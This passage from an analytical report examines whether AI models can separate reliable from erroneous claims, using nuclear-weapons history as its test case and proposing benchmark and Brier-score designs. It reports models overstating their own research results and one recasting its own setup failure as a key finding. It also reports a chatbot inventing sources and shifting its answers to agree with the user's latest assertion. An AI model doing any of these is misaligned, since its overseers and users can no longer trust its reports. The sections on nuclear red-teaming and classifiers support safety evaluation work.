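recall = errors caught / all errors

precision = correct alarms / all alarms

A checker that objects to every sentence has perfect recall but is useless.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on SPOT, a set of 91 real errors in 83 papers. The papers date from 2024 onward and cover ten fields. Their own authors had admitted the errors, 32 of which led to retractions and 59 to published corrections. The researchers gave each model the papers, including figures, and asked it to list every error and its location.

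The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1 percent and a precision of 6.1 percent, so about one in 16 of the errors it reported matched a known error. Several other models found almost no errors. The models also rarely found the same error when the researchers repeated the test. With four attempts per paper, o3 found 37.8 percent of the errors at least once. It did much better at mathematics, finding 62.6 percent of the errors in equations and proofs in four attempts. It found none of the duplicated figures.

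The precision figure may be too low. Son and colleagues counted an alarm as false unless it matched an error on their list, even if it pointed to a real mistake that nobody had noticed. They thought such cases were very unlikely, based on case studies with experts. But *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which tests models on mathematics papers that their authors later corrected, treats precision measured this way as a lower bound, because the authors may have missed other errors or left them unlisted.

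*To Err Is Human* (2025) gives some reason to think that unlisted errors are common. Its researchers used GPT-5 to check published AI papers and had human experts examine 316 of the mistakes it flagged. The experts confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2 percent. The checker flagged an average of 5.9 mistakes in papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, compared with 3.8 in papers from 2021. These were objective mistakes of all sizes, whereas SPOT's were serious enough to need a correction or retraction, so the large difference in precision comes partly from what counted as a correct flag. The experts looked only at what the checker had flagged, so the experiment doesn't show how many mistakes the checker missed.

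*FLAWS*, another test from late 2025, used 713 errors that models had inserted into peer-reviewed papers, each of which invalidated a main claim. GPT-5 did best of five leading models, including the error among its ten best guesses 39.1 percent of the time.

Newer systems do much better on mathematics. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 percent of them in a single pass, while the Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model many times, found 89.7 percent. The tool divides a paper into segments, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, and has separate agents check each segment with access to the whole paper. Another agent then combines their reports and uses web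 searches to remove references to theorems or papers that don't exist.

One of the papers, on dual Banach spaces, made a false claim about a class of linear maps. The single pass did not catch the error, but the longer process produced a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem. A model can thus find an error that the author missed in a technical argument, without being told that the paper is wrong.

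The improvement since SPOT is smaller than it looks. Jayaram and colleagues list 21.1 percent as the earlier record, but that figure covers every type of error, including the duplicated figures that o3 couldn't find. They also used a grader that accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, which they acknowledge makes the scores not directly comparable. Son and colleagues chose recent papers so that models from early 2025 would not have been trained on reports of their errors, but a model from 2026 may have been trained on the retraction notices.

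Jayaram and colleagues report no precision for this test, but they explain why precision matters. If a model raises ten possible problems each time it checks a paper and has a 10 percent chance of finding a critical one, a user who runs it ten times has to check about 100 problems to find one that is real and critical. Their tool is supposed to avoid this, with mixed success. Authors tried it on papers they were about to submit to two conferences. At STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, 55.8 percent of the 124 authors who answered a survey said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. At ICML, a machine learning conference, 64.8 percent of 733 said so. Over 90 percent at both conferences still found it helpful, and more than a third of the ICML group said it had found significant errors in their theory. An author who knows the subject can quickly discard a false alarm, which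 a novice reading about nuclear weapons may be unable to do.

Researchers now often plant errors in papers instead of collecting natural ones, because they can make as many as they need. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) uses 3,365 planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) uses 100 planted errors in ten papers. All the systems in that test struggled to notice when a paper left out something it should have mentioned, and the test did not measure precision. The paper also reports that Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago caught 71.6 percent of errors with its best system in a similar test. Planted errors may not resemble natural ones.

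Omissions also weaken the official record on nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's history of deployments left out Libya and the Azores, and its list of places gives no sign that anything is missing. A model could detect the gap only by drawing on other documents that showed American weapons there.

Some models flag errors in so many articles that the flags are uninformative. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models whether thousands of ordinary journal articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, and told them to leave out anything uncertain. Google's Gemma 3 flagged at least 97 percent of the articles in every journal. The other two models, from OpenAI and DeepSeek, flagged between 58 and 95 percent, depending on the journal. Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand and found two with plausible errors, but both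 errors were too complex for him to be sure about. Other flags were wrong or concerned trivial slips, such as a missing decimal point.

### Errors that a computer can confirm

A model that can run a calculation can check a claim against the result instead of relying on its own judgment. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a model rerun the calculations behind economics articles using the published data and code. Across 4,452 packages of data and code, it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A discrepancy may be trivial, but anyone can check whether it exists by rerunning the same code.

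*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote and reviewed 936 studies over twelve weeks. The agents were reliable checkers when they could run the code. In the first of the 35 participating laboratories, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours.

Mathematics has an even stricter check, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished translating into Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of a kind of symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines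 of Lean in 24 days.

The agents found mistakes in the published articles. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, wrong table entries and conditions that an author had forgotten to state. However, the new proof also had to depart from the published one in 34 noteworthy ways. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* how the team proved it by another route.

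Like a reader of the nuclear literature, the agents started with a large body of specialist writing that contained errors nobody had marked. They finished with a correct version, but they did not have to decide which authors to trust. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, rejected steps that did not follow, however many mathematicians had accepted them. The agents could keep trying until a step passed, and the check did not depend on anyone being permitted to comment.

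Even this check covers less than people sometimes assume. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that a sign error has since led the authors to retract three of the papers without Lean code. The post argues that Lean code is strong evidence, but that readers should first run some tests on code written by an AI, and that in many cases nobody has yet done so systematically.

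Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that a model may change an argument while translating it into Lean. They show that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The Lean version does not match the written proof. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the checked proof still establishes it, but the check does not show that the written argument is sound.

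The location of a bomb in 1956 can't be derived from axioms alone, so a historian using a proof checker such as Lean would have to supply premises taken from documents. The program could check that the conclusion follows from those premises, but not that the premises are true. The reasoning about Iceland could have passed such a check, because it seems to have rested on the false premise that the missing name was a country.

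The same limit applies to calculations about physical objects. A computer can confirm that an answer follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe the real object. Scientists check the assumptions by measurement, but for many nuclear claims the relevant measurements are secret and nobody outside the government can repeat them.

Someone who found the flaw in the published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem might have wrongly concluded that the theorem was false. Likewise, if a model finds a mistake in an argument for a nuclear claim, it has shown only that the argument fails, and the claim may still be true.

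### Which sources models believe

When documents disagree and no calculation can settle the matter, a model has to judge the documents. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models contested questions and real web pages that argued for opposite answers. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

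If a model that judged sources by their relevance to the question had been asked whether the United States kept nuclear weapons in Iceland, it would probably have favored the National Security Archive's uncorrected announcement over the correction, because the correction's title names only the two Japanese islands. The models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones may use evidence differently.

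Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tested more recent models on European Union law, where an official correction settles which text is right. The EU publishes its laws in many languages and sometimes corrects a mistake in one of them. For example, the French version of a directive on drivers' working time originally required employers to keep records for at least one year instead of two. The EU publishes such corrections separately and leaves the original text online.

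Gracia first looked for the mistakes in public training data. A legal dataset still contained the wrong text for 1,989 (95.5 percent) of the 2,082 corrections he could test. He also found about 12,200 retracted papers in a large scientific dataset and estimated that the dataset contained no mention of the retraction for 79 percent of them.

He then asked five models 59 questions on which the wrong and corrected laws gave different answers, without letting them look anything up. More than half of their answers matched neither version. Of the rest, 45 percent matched the wrong one. A model said it didn't know in only one of the 295 answers. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

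Gracia also showed the models both versions of each passage and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53 percent of the time, little better than chance, and telling them which law the passages came from made no difference. The four larger models chose whichever passage came second in 82 to 95 percent of cases. When he labeled one passage as the original and the other as the correction, and gave their dates, the same four models chose correctly 99 to 100 percent of the time.

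The models could therefore use a correction when it was identifiable as one, but they could not recognize the right text from its content alone. This is unsurprising, because one year and two years are both plausible periods for keeping records. Many claims in nuclear history are similar. For example, a bomb could plausibly have arrived at a base in either February or March.

The study has serious weaknesses. One AI model did nearly all of the reading and grading, and Gracia co-founded a company that makes the measuring tool he used. The labeled version of the test was also very easy because the label more or less gave away the answer. The study also doesn't show that the models' wrong answers came from the datasets he examined. But its main finding fits Thelwall's findings on retracted science.

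Thelwall tested whether models could recognize 161 retracted articles, chosen because they had received the most attention on social media and elsewhere. Journals had retracted all of them well before the models' training data ended. He gave each model an article's title and abstract and asked whether the journal had retracted it. OpenAI's model recognized 18 percent of the retractions, Gemma 3 16 percent, and DeepSeek's model 12 percent. Wrong answers often included the justification that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction. Three articles in a separate set had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models recognized this in eight of nine cases.

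The models produced only 55 false claims of retraction across more than 34,000 articles that no journal had retracted. Some of these claims came with a detailed, made-up retraction notice. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, it usually gave the wrong reason. For example, Gemma 3 correctly reported that a journal had retracted a famous paper on superconductivity, but it mentioned fabricated data, which the official notice did not.

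The models also tended to recognize the same articles. All three recognized 14 of the retractions and missed 125, whereas Thelwall would have expected all three to recognize fewer than one if their answers had been independent. Someone who asked a second model to confirm the first would usually have received the same wrong answer.

These models could not search the web, and a model that can would probably do much better, because journals publish retraction notices. Search would probably help less with nuclear weapons literature. A retraction notice names the article it withdraws and usually appears with it, but the correction of a claim about nuclear history may be on a separate page or may not exist.

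### When chatbots can read the correction

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested how chatbots' answers change when a correction appears online. From February 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini about claims shortly before publishing its articles on those claims, then asked again afterward. In the first five months, it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so the error rate is unknown.

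Many of the errors were about images. For example, several models said that an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window was real. Others were about written claims and documents. A Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, but then added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs. To support this, it linked to articles it had retrieved, which were the kind of fake news that Full Fact regularly debunks.

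Published fact checks often helped models correct their errors. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer after Full Fact published its article, and the same happened with a video from a Green Party candidate. Grok cited Full Fact when it corrected itself about an image of burning ambulances, and a Gemini model did the same about a false story of a confrontation in the House of Commons. But Grok, after correcting a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, wrongly denied that he was the mayor of New York, and two Gemini models continued to say that a fake image of Earth was real.

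Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said its own website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. OpenAI also said the trial did not reflect how people normally use ChatGPT, and that giving a model a link to a social media post is different from giving it the image. These are reasonable objections to using the trial to measure current products. They matter less when comparing answers before and after a fact check, though a model's answers can also change from one attempt to the next.

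A model can recognize a retraction, choose the current version of a law or drop a debunked news story only if someone has published a correction. The model must also have the correction available when it answers, or have learned it well enough in training to connect it with the claim. It can find a bad step in a proof or two numbers that disagree without a published correction, because the evidence is in the text. Models could also pick the real abstract in BrainBench without one, although they needed training on a great deal of mostly sound neuroscience.

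For nuclear weapons, the no-comment rule prevents many of the corrections that the first set of abilities requires. Some exist anyway, such as Norris's admission about Iceland and the official release of the B-53's yield. A model that can search should handle these cases fairly well if it finds the right page. If no informed person has publicly corrected an error, a search may only return more copies of it.

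### Confidence and admitting ignorance

A model's confidence is useful only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This was true in BrainBench, but Son and colleagues found that the models in SPOT reported low confidence in nearly everything they flagged. Low confidence may have been appropriate, given how often the models were wrong, but readers could not use it to decide which flagged items were worth checking.

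*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of whether models can spot invented citations, found better calibration in newer models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 had the best calibration and the best balance of recall and precision among the models compared, but Opus 4.7 flagged 15.4 percent of the genuine citations as fake. *HALLMARK* takes 2 percent as a realistic share of invented citations in conference papers. At that rate, 1,000 citations would include 20 fakes, and Opus 4.7 would wrongly flag about 151 of the 980 real ones. Even if it caught all 20 fakes, only about 12 percent of the citations it flagged would be fake.

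The same arithmetic applies to hoaxes in a mostly honest literature. If a reader asked a model to pick out planted falsehoods, most of the statements it flagged would be true unless it very rarely raised false alarms. The smallest models in HALLMARK flagged more than 95 percent of all citations, and Gemma 3 similarly reported errors in nearly every article.

HALLMARK's answer key also needed correcting. When its researchers audited it, they found that 27 supposedly invented papers were real. Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of these as fake and Opus 4.7 had flagged eight, and the original key would have counted these mistakes as correct answers. The researchers could correct the key by looking for the papers, but someone who made a similar mistake in an answer key for nuclear claims might never find out.

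Models can also be inconsistent on easy questions. Google DeepMind released a test in December 2026 that gives credit only when a model answers an easy question correctly every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a competitor's model had the top score, 92.4 percent. The test is strict because a model that is right 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of answering correctly 100 times in a row, if its mistakes are independent. Even perfect consistency would not show that an answer was true, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

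The evidence on abstention is less encouraging. The models Gracia tested almost never said they didn't know, although his short prompt pushed them to answer. When wrong answers carried a heavy penalty, the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested would have scored higher by never answering. Neither test included the newest models.

### How models judge their own work

A researcher sorting the nuclear literature would have to judge individual claims and also notice when a finding looks wrong and recheck it, as Norris and his co-authors did after officials objected to their conclusion about Iceland. The research group Epoch AI has tested whether models can do this kind of work to the standard it expects of its own employees.

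Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. In one research task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A human researcher might also set the limit too low, but should become suspicious when more than a fifth of the answers are missing.

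Models also exaggerate their own results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another Epoch test, in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, without having seen it. Their best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, but their reports made the results sound better than they were.

Epoch tested newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best, 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also favored their own output over better work by people.

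Relying on a model's first answer is risky when the evidence fits at first glance, as the dates for Iceland did. If models also favor their own work over better human work, asking a model to review that answer is a weak check, even if it is given the historian's correction.

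## Tests and incidents involving nuclear questions

AI companies have published some tests of the risk that their models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Most of these measure whether a model knows nuclear science or whether a filter recognizes a dangerous conversation. No published test appears to measure how well a model can tell which disputed claims about nuclear weapons are true.

### OpenAI's nuclear questions

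Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. In December 2024, OpenAI described a fairly detailed set of nuclear tests in its card for o1, an early reasoning model. Experts held open-ended conversations with o1 to see whether it could help with steps in developing a nuclear or radiological weapon. OpenAI also gave o1 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and related subjects, such as how to detect nuclear material and how thieves might divert it. According to OpenAI, another 87 questions required extra calculations, connections between fields and tacit knowledge (know-how that experts seldom write down).

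Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote both sets of questions. OpenAI reported a score of 70 percent on the harder set, or about 61 of 87 questions right. Because the set is so small, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way.

These questions tested knowledge and calculation more than the ability to tell reliable claims from erroneous ones. In a multiple-choice question, a model must pick the true answer from several, but question writers usually invent the false ones rather than use errors that have been published and repeated. Hecla also needed answers that he could defend from unclassified sources, which probably ruled out most disputed claims. A model could therefore answer every question correctly and still repeat errors from the literature.

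OpenAI concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon, but called this assessment "limited by what we can test" and said a full evaluation would require the Department of Energy. An expert working from unclassified information can tell when an answer contradicts textbook physics, but can only guess whether a claim is true if checking it would take a weapons laboratory.

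Nuclear risk has since become less prominent in OpenAI's published work. In its first safety framework, OpenAI tracked it together with chemical, biological and radiological threats (CBRN). OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* rated that model's CBRN risk as Medium, the highest level at which the company allowed a release. Because the rating combined all four threats, readers can learn little from it about any one of them. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk to a list of research areas that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking.

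OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context." It also cites physical obstacles, such as getting fissile material, and prioritizes tests on biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven main points about the model's safety, none about nuclear weapons.

### What Anthropic and the NNSA have published

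The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after US nuclear weapons, has the records that outside experts lack. It began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). In a top secret computing environment, NNSA staff looked for weaknesses in the models ("red teaming") by trying to get information from them that could help someone make a weapon.

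The testers probably had to judge whether an answer was correct in order to decide whether it was dangerous, so their notes may contain the best evidence of how well a model handles nuclear claims. When the project became public, Firstpost noted that Anthropic had not disclosed any findings, and the company's later account of the work doesn't give any either.

Anthropic's August 2025 account is mainly about a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

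Nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been concerning, because the 5.2 percent of concerning prompts that the classifier missed account for all of the 3.8 percent of labels that were wrong. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of prompts at more than 300. If the reported test used about 300, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3.6 percent would still have a 5 percent chance of flagging none of them. The classifier did raise false alarms in real use. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. Another program then reviewed these conversations in groups and identified them as harmless.

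The answer key for this test came from people who know the classified facts, but it covered only whether a conversation was worrying, not whether the claims in it were true. The classifier should flag a request for help with a weapon design whether or not the design would work. This is probably part of why the NNSA could share its list, since it could describe suspicious behavior without confirming any technical claim.

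Anthropic's published tests have also narrowed. Its card for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, still had a CBRN heading, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections only on chemical and biological weapons, not nuclear ones. In the biology tests, experts found that some of the model's figures for doses and production yields were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. The NNSA may have seen the same pattern in its own tests, but it has published nothing comparable.

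### Khlaaf's objection

Gault (2025) asked in the *WIRED* article *Anthropic Has a Plan* whether the classifier would work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks it is mostly for show. The institute summarizes her view of Anthropic's promise as "both a magic trick and security theater." Khlaaf has a background in nuclear safety and wrote *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a critical study of AI's effect on nuclear regulation, with the engineer Sofia Guerra.

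She argues that a model is only as good as its training data. If nobody trained Claude on nuclear secrets, it could not have revealed any, however skillfully the NNSA questioned it. We would learn from a poor performance what was missing from the training data, but very little about whether the questions were thorough or what a model with better data could do.

Anthropic justifies the work by arguing that, as models become more capable, developers need to keep checking whether those models can provide dangerous technical knowledge. That is a good reason to build a classifier early, but it doesn't address Khlaaf's point about how to interpret the tests.

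She is right that a poor result is ambiguous. But she treats secrets as the main danger, when much of what worries officials is already in the open literature, mixed with errors. A model could have been trained on all of that material without being exposed to any secrets. If the model sorted it well, a reader could use the model to learn things that the government would rather not confirm. Models can also sometimes identify errors in their training text, as the agents that repaired published proofs for Axiom did.

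Testers could do more to find out why a model did badly. If it can state both published versions of a disputed fact but rates them equally likely, it has the data but lacks the judgement. If it can't state either, Khlaaf's explanation fits. A model may also be able to answer but refuse. Refusals would lower the scores, so Anthropic runs its biology tests on versions of its models without the usual safeguards. Studies of whether a model will answer a dangerous question do not show that the answer is right.

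### Civil facts and policy choices

Tests on harmless nuclear subjects are easier to publish. In 2023, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, released NuclearQA, a set of 100 nuclear science questions written by experts. Even the best models they tested did poorly, but those models are now very old. Like Hecla's questions, NuclearQA's mainly test whether a model knows established science and can apply it.

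*ChatGPT* (Pan 2023) came closer to testing how a model treats a false claim. Yanliang Pan, then a graduate student in nonproliferation, asked an early version of ChatGPT who could make fuel for a type of Russian reactor. The answer included a nonexistent plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan. When he asked for a source, ChatGPT cited nonexistent web pages, which it attributed to respected institutions, and later gave a made-up quotation from a company director.

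Pan then objected that there was no such plant in Stepnogorsk, and the chatbot moved it to another city, Ust-Kamenogorsk, where Kazakhstan does have one. When he suggested that the country had two plants, the chatbot agreed and put the second one back in Stepnogorsk. Finally he told it that this had been a test and that there was only one plant, and it agreed again. Its answers changed to match whatever he had last said, so they gave him no independent evidence.

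Pan informally tested one chatbot on one fact and judged its answers against his own knowledge. He also found the same chatbot surprisingly accurate on arms control treaties between the United States and Russia. Current models are much better, but the method is still good because pushing a model toward a false claim, and then away from it, shows whether the model had any basis for its first answer.

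*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on nuclear questions that have no right answer. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios in which a government must decide, for example, how far to escalate a crisis or whether to join an arms control agreement. The researchers put each version of each scenario to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising.

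The scenarios and responses are public, which is possible because there is no answer key to protect. For a test of whether models can sort reliable claims from erroneous ones, the most important result is that all five runs gave the same answer to the escalation questions only 43 percent of the time. Factual questions may well produce more consistent answers, but if a test asked each question only once, a lucky guess could look like good judgement.

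### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The report was false, and the error came from a chatbot, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story from that September. Four sources told Lillis and Cohen that the military had planned to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air.

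An analyst at a special operations command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. According to Lillis and Cohen, the chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Officials checked the report's origin only just before the operation. One source told CNN that it "almost started a war."

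The sources were anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii where the original intelligence came from responded to CNN. The reporters could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former official told them that most of the government's internal tools are copies of commercial ones. It is also unclear whether the model misread the manifest, relied on a bad open source, or combined accurate information incorrectly. Only relying on a bad open source would involve the kind of sorting that readers of the nuclear literature have to do.

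One case can't provide an error rate either. Nobody outside the government knows how many reports analysts have written this way or how many were right, and a correct report would not have made the news. One source said that similar fabrications had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community.

The clearest lesson is that the way a claim is presented can hide the reasons for doubting it. The second use of AI added no evidence, but it put a chatbot's guess into a format that officers had learned to trust. Anyone who had seen the original exchange would have known to check the guess. The same thing happened more slowly with Iceland, when newspapers turned a guess about a blacked-out word into a statement of fact.

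### Why a public test on weapon design would be an answer key

The obvious test of sorting ability would measure how often a model agrees with true or false marks on a few hundred published claims about weapon design. Anyone who could read the marks would no longer need the model, because the marks would already show which claims are reliable. Developers, or anyone with an open model, could also train on the marked claims and so improve that ability.

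People with clearances could not publish such a key without breaking GEN-16. People without clearances could try, but their key might be wrong. And if it was right, it might be Restricted Data from the moment they wrote it. Zhang and Henderson recall the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information, after which the government classified his work. (This was no verdict on whether his design was accurate.)

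Publishing the claims and the scores while hiding the marks would not be safe. Ten true-or-false claims have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible keys. Suppose a laboratory announces that a certain public model judged nine of the ten correctly. Anyone can put the same ten claims to the model and see its answers. Exactly one of those answers is wrong, so only ten keys remain. In general, a score of *k* out of *n* leaves

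*n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)

possible keys. Scores from a few more models on the same claims would soon narrow these down to one.

### A harmless alternative

Historical facts make a much safer test. Researchers could use facts that a government declassified after a model's training ended, such as where it once stored a weapon or how many it had in a given year. The model could have read the earlier guesses but not the official answer, whereas it may simply remember the announced yield of the B-53.

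Few such facts are available. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1, so a test of that model could use only what governments have released since then. An older model could be tested on more years of releases, but its score would be weaker evidence about current models. Researchers could keep adding facts to the test and use only those released after each model's cutoff.

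For every new fact, the researchers would search the earlier literature for correct and incorrect claims about it. The incorrect claims must come from that literature. If the researchers made them up, as question writers do, a model could reject them just because it had never seen them, and the test would miss the copied errors that matter most in this literature.

A test could also include known hoaxes, such as red mercury, and corrected errors, such as the guess about Iceland. But the model may have read the corrections, so these items mostly test whether it has learned from a public rebuttal, and they need a separate score. A model that did well on the old hoaxes but no better than chance on the new releases would be good at recalling corrections but have little ability to judge claims without them. Mixing the two groups would also create a shortcut if most of the true items were historical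 claims and most of the false ones were hoaxes, because a model could then pass by recognizing how hoaxes are written.

The model should first answer without searching the web, then again with access to pages from before the release. Jensen and colleagues recommend asking every question several times and shuffling the options. Shuffling matters because most of the models Gracia tested on European law tended to choose the last passage.

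A model's score should also be compared with a baseline, such as a simple count of how many earlier sources made each claim, or the score of a group of historians who have not yet seen the release. A model that can't beat the count may only be repeating the majority. If a model scores 70 percent on 100 claims, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, and it is wider if many of the claims come from the same document. The official answers may also contain mistakes, as the Pentagon's list of deployments did, so researchers should look for a second document wherever they can.

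Even a good result would apply mainly to historical claims. A model might do better on technical claims, because it can check some of them against physics, but it could also do worse if the unclassified record of where bombs were is more reliable than the public writing about how they work.

### Scoring the confidence as well as the answer

Accuracy, the share of right answers, does not distinguish cautious mistakes from confident ones. This is a serious limitation when some models are more willing to guess than others. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

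The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, takes confidence into account. The model states a probability *f* that each claim is true. The outcome *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For *N* claims, the score is

(1/*N*) Σ (*fᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²,

so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

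In this example, two imaginary models judge six claims from nuclear history. The claims are too old for a real test, but they are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Claim | True? | Model A | Squared error | Model B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The B-53 had a yield of 9 megatons | Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Iceland was one of the Pentagon's blacked-out names | No | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 1 |
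| The US kept nuclear weapons on Okinawa before 1972 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Red mercury was a real Soviet weapons material | No | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0 |
| The US kept bombs at Thule in 1958 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0 |
| The US Army ran the Nth Country Experiment | No | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **0.11** | | **0.17** |

Both models are wrong only about Iceland, so both have an accuracy of five out of six. Model A has the better Brier score because it expressed some doubt about Iceland and Model B expressed none. A model gets its best expected Brier score by stating the probability it actually assigns to a claim, so overstating its confidence does not help. That makes the Brier score better suited to this purpose than the usual tests that Kalai and colleagues criticized, in which guessing can raise a score but never lower it.

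A single Brier score mixes sorting ability with calibration, but the two can be separated. Suppose a model rates 100 claims, of which 60 are true. It gives 50 of them an 80 percent chance of being true, and 40 of those are. It gives the other 50 a 40 percent chance, and 20 of those are true. The model is perfectly calibrated, has some sorting ability, and scores 0.20. Rating every claim 60 percent likely, which involves no sorting, scores 0.24.

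Suppose another model divides the claims into the same two groups but gives them 95 percent and 10 percent. It sorts the claims equally well, and its accuracy is still 70 percent. But its score is about 0.26, worse than that of the model that rated everything alike, because the penalty for overconfidence outweighs the benefit of sorting. Researchers should therefore report sorting and calibration separately, since a user who knows a model is overconfident could discount its stated probabilities and still use its sorting.

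### Classified grading

The NNSA could directly test whether a model can sort reliable from erroneous weapons claims, an ability for which the historical test gives only indirect evidence. Its experts, who are best able to write the answer key, could choose the claims, mark the model's answers in a secure environment and publish only a summary. OpenAI's framework similarly states that a full study of nuclear risk in general needs a classified setting.

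Both the claims and the marks would have to stay secret, for the reason given in the ten-claim example. Outsiders could then not check whether the claims were a fair sample, whether the graders were right, or whether the model had failed because it lacked data, as Khlaaf would suspect. They can check all of this in a test on declassified history, along with the official documents behind each answer.

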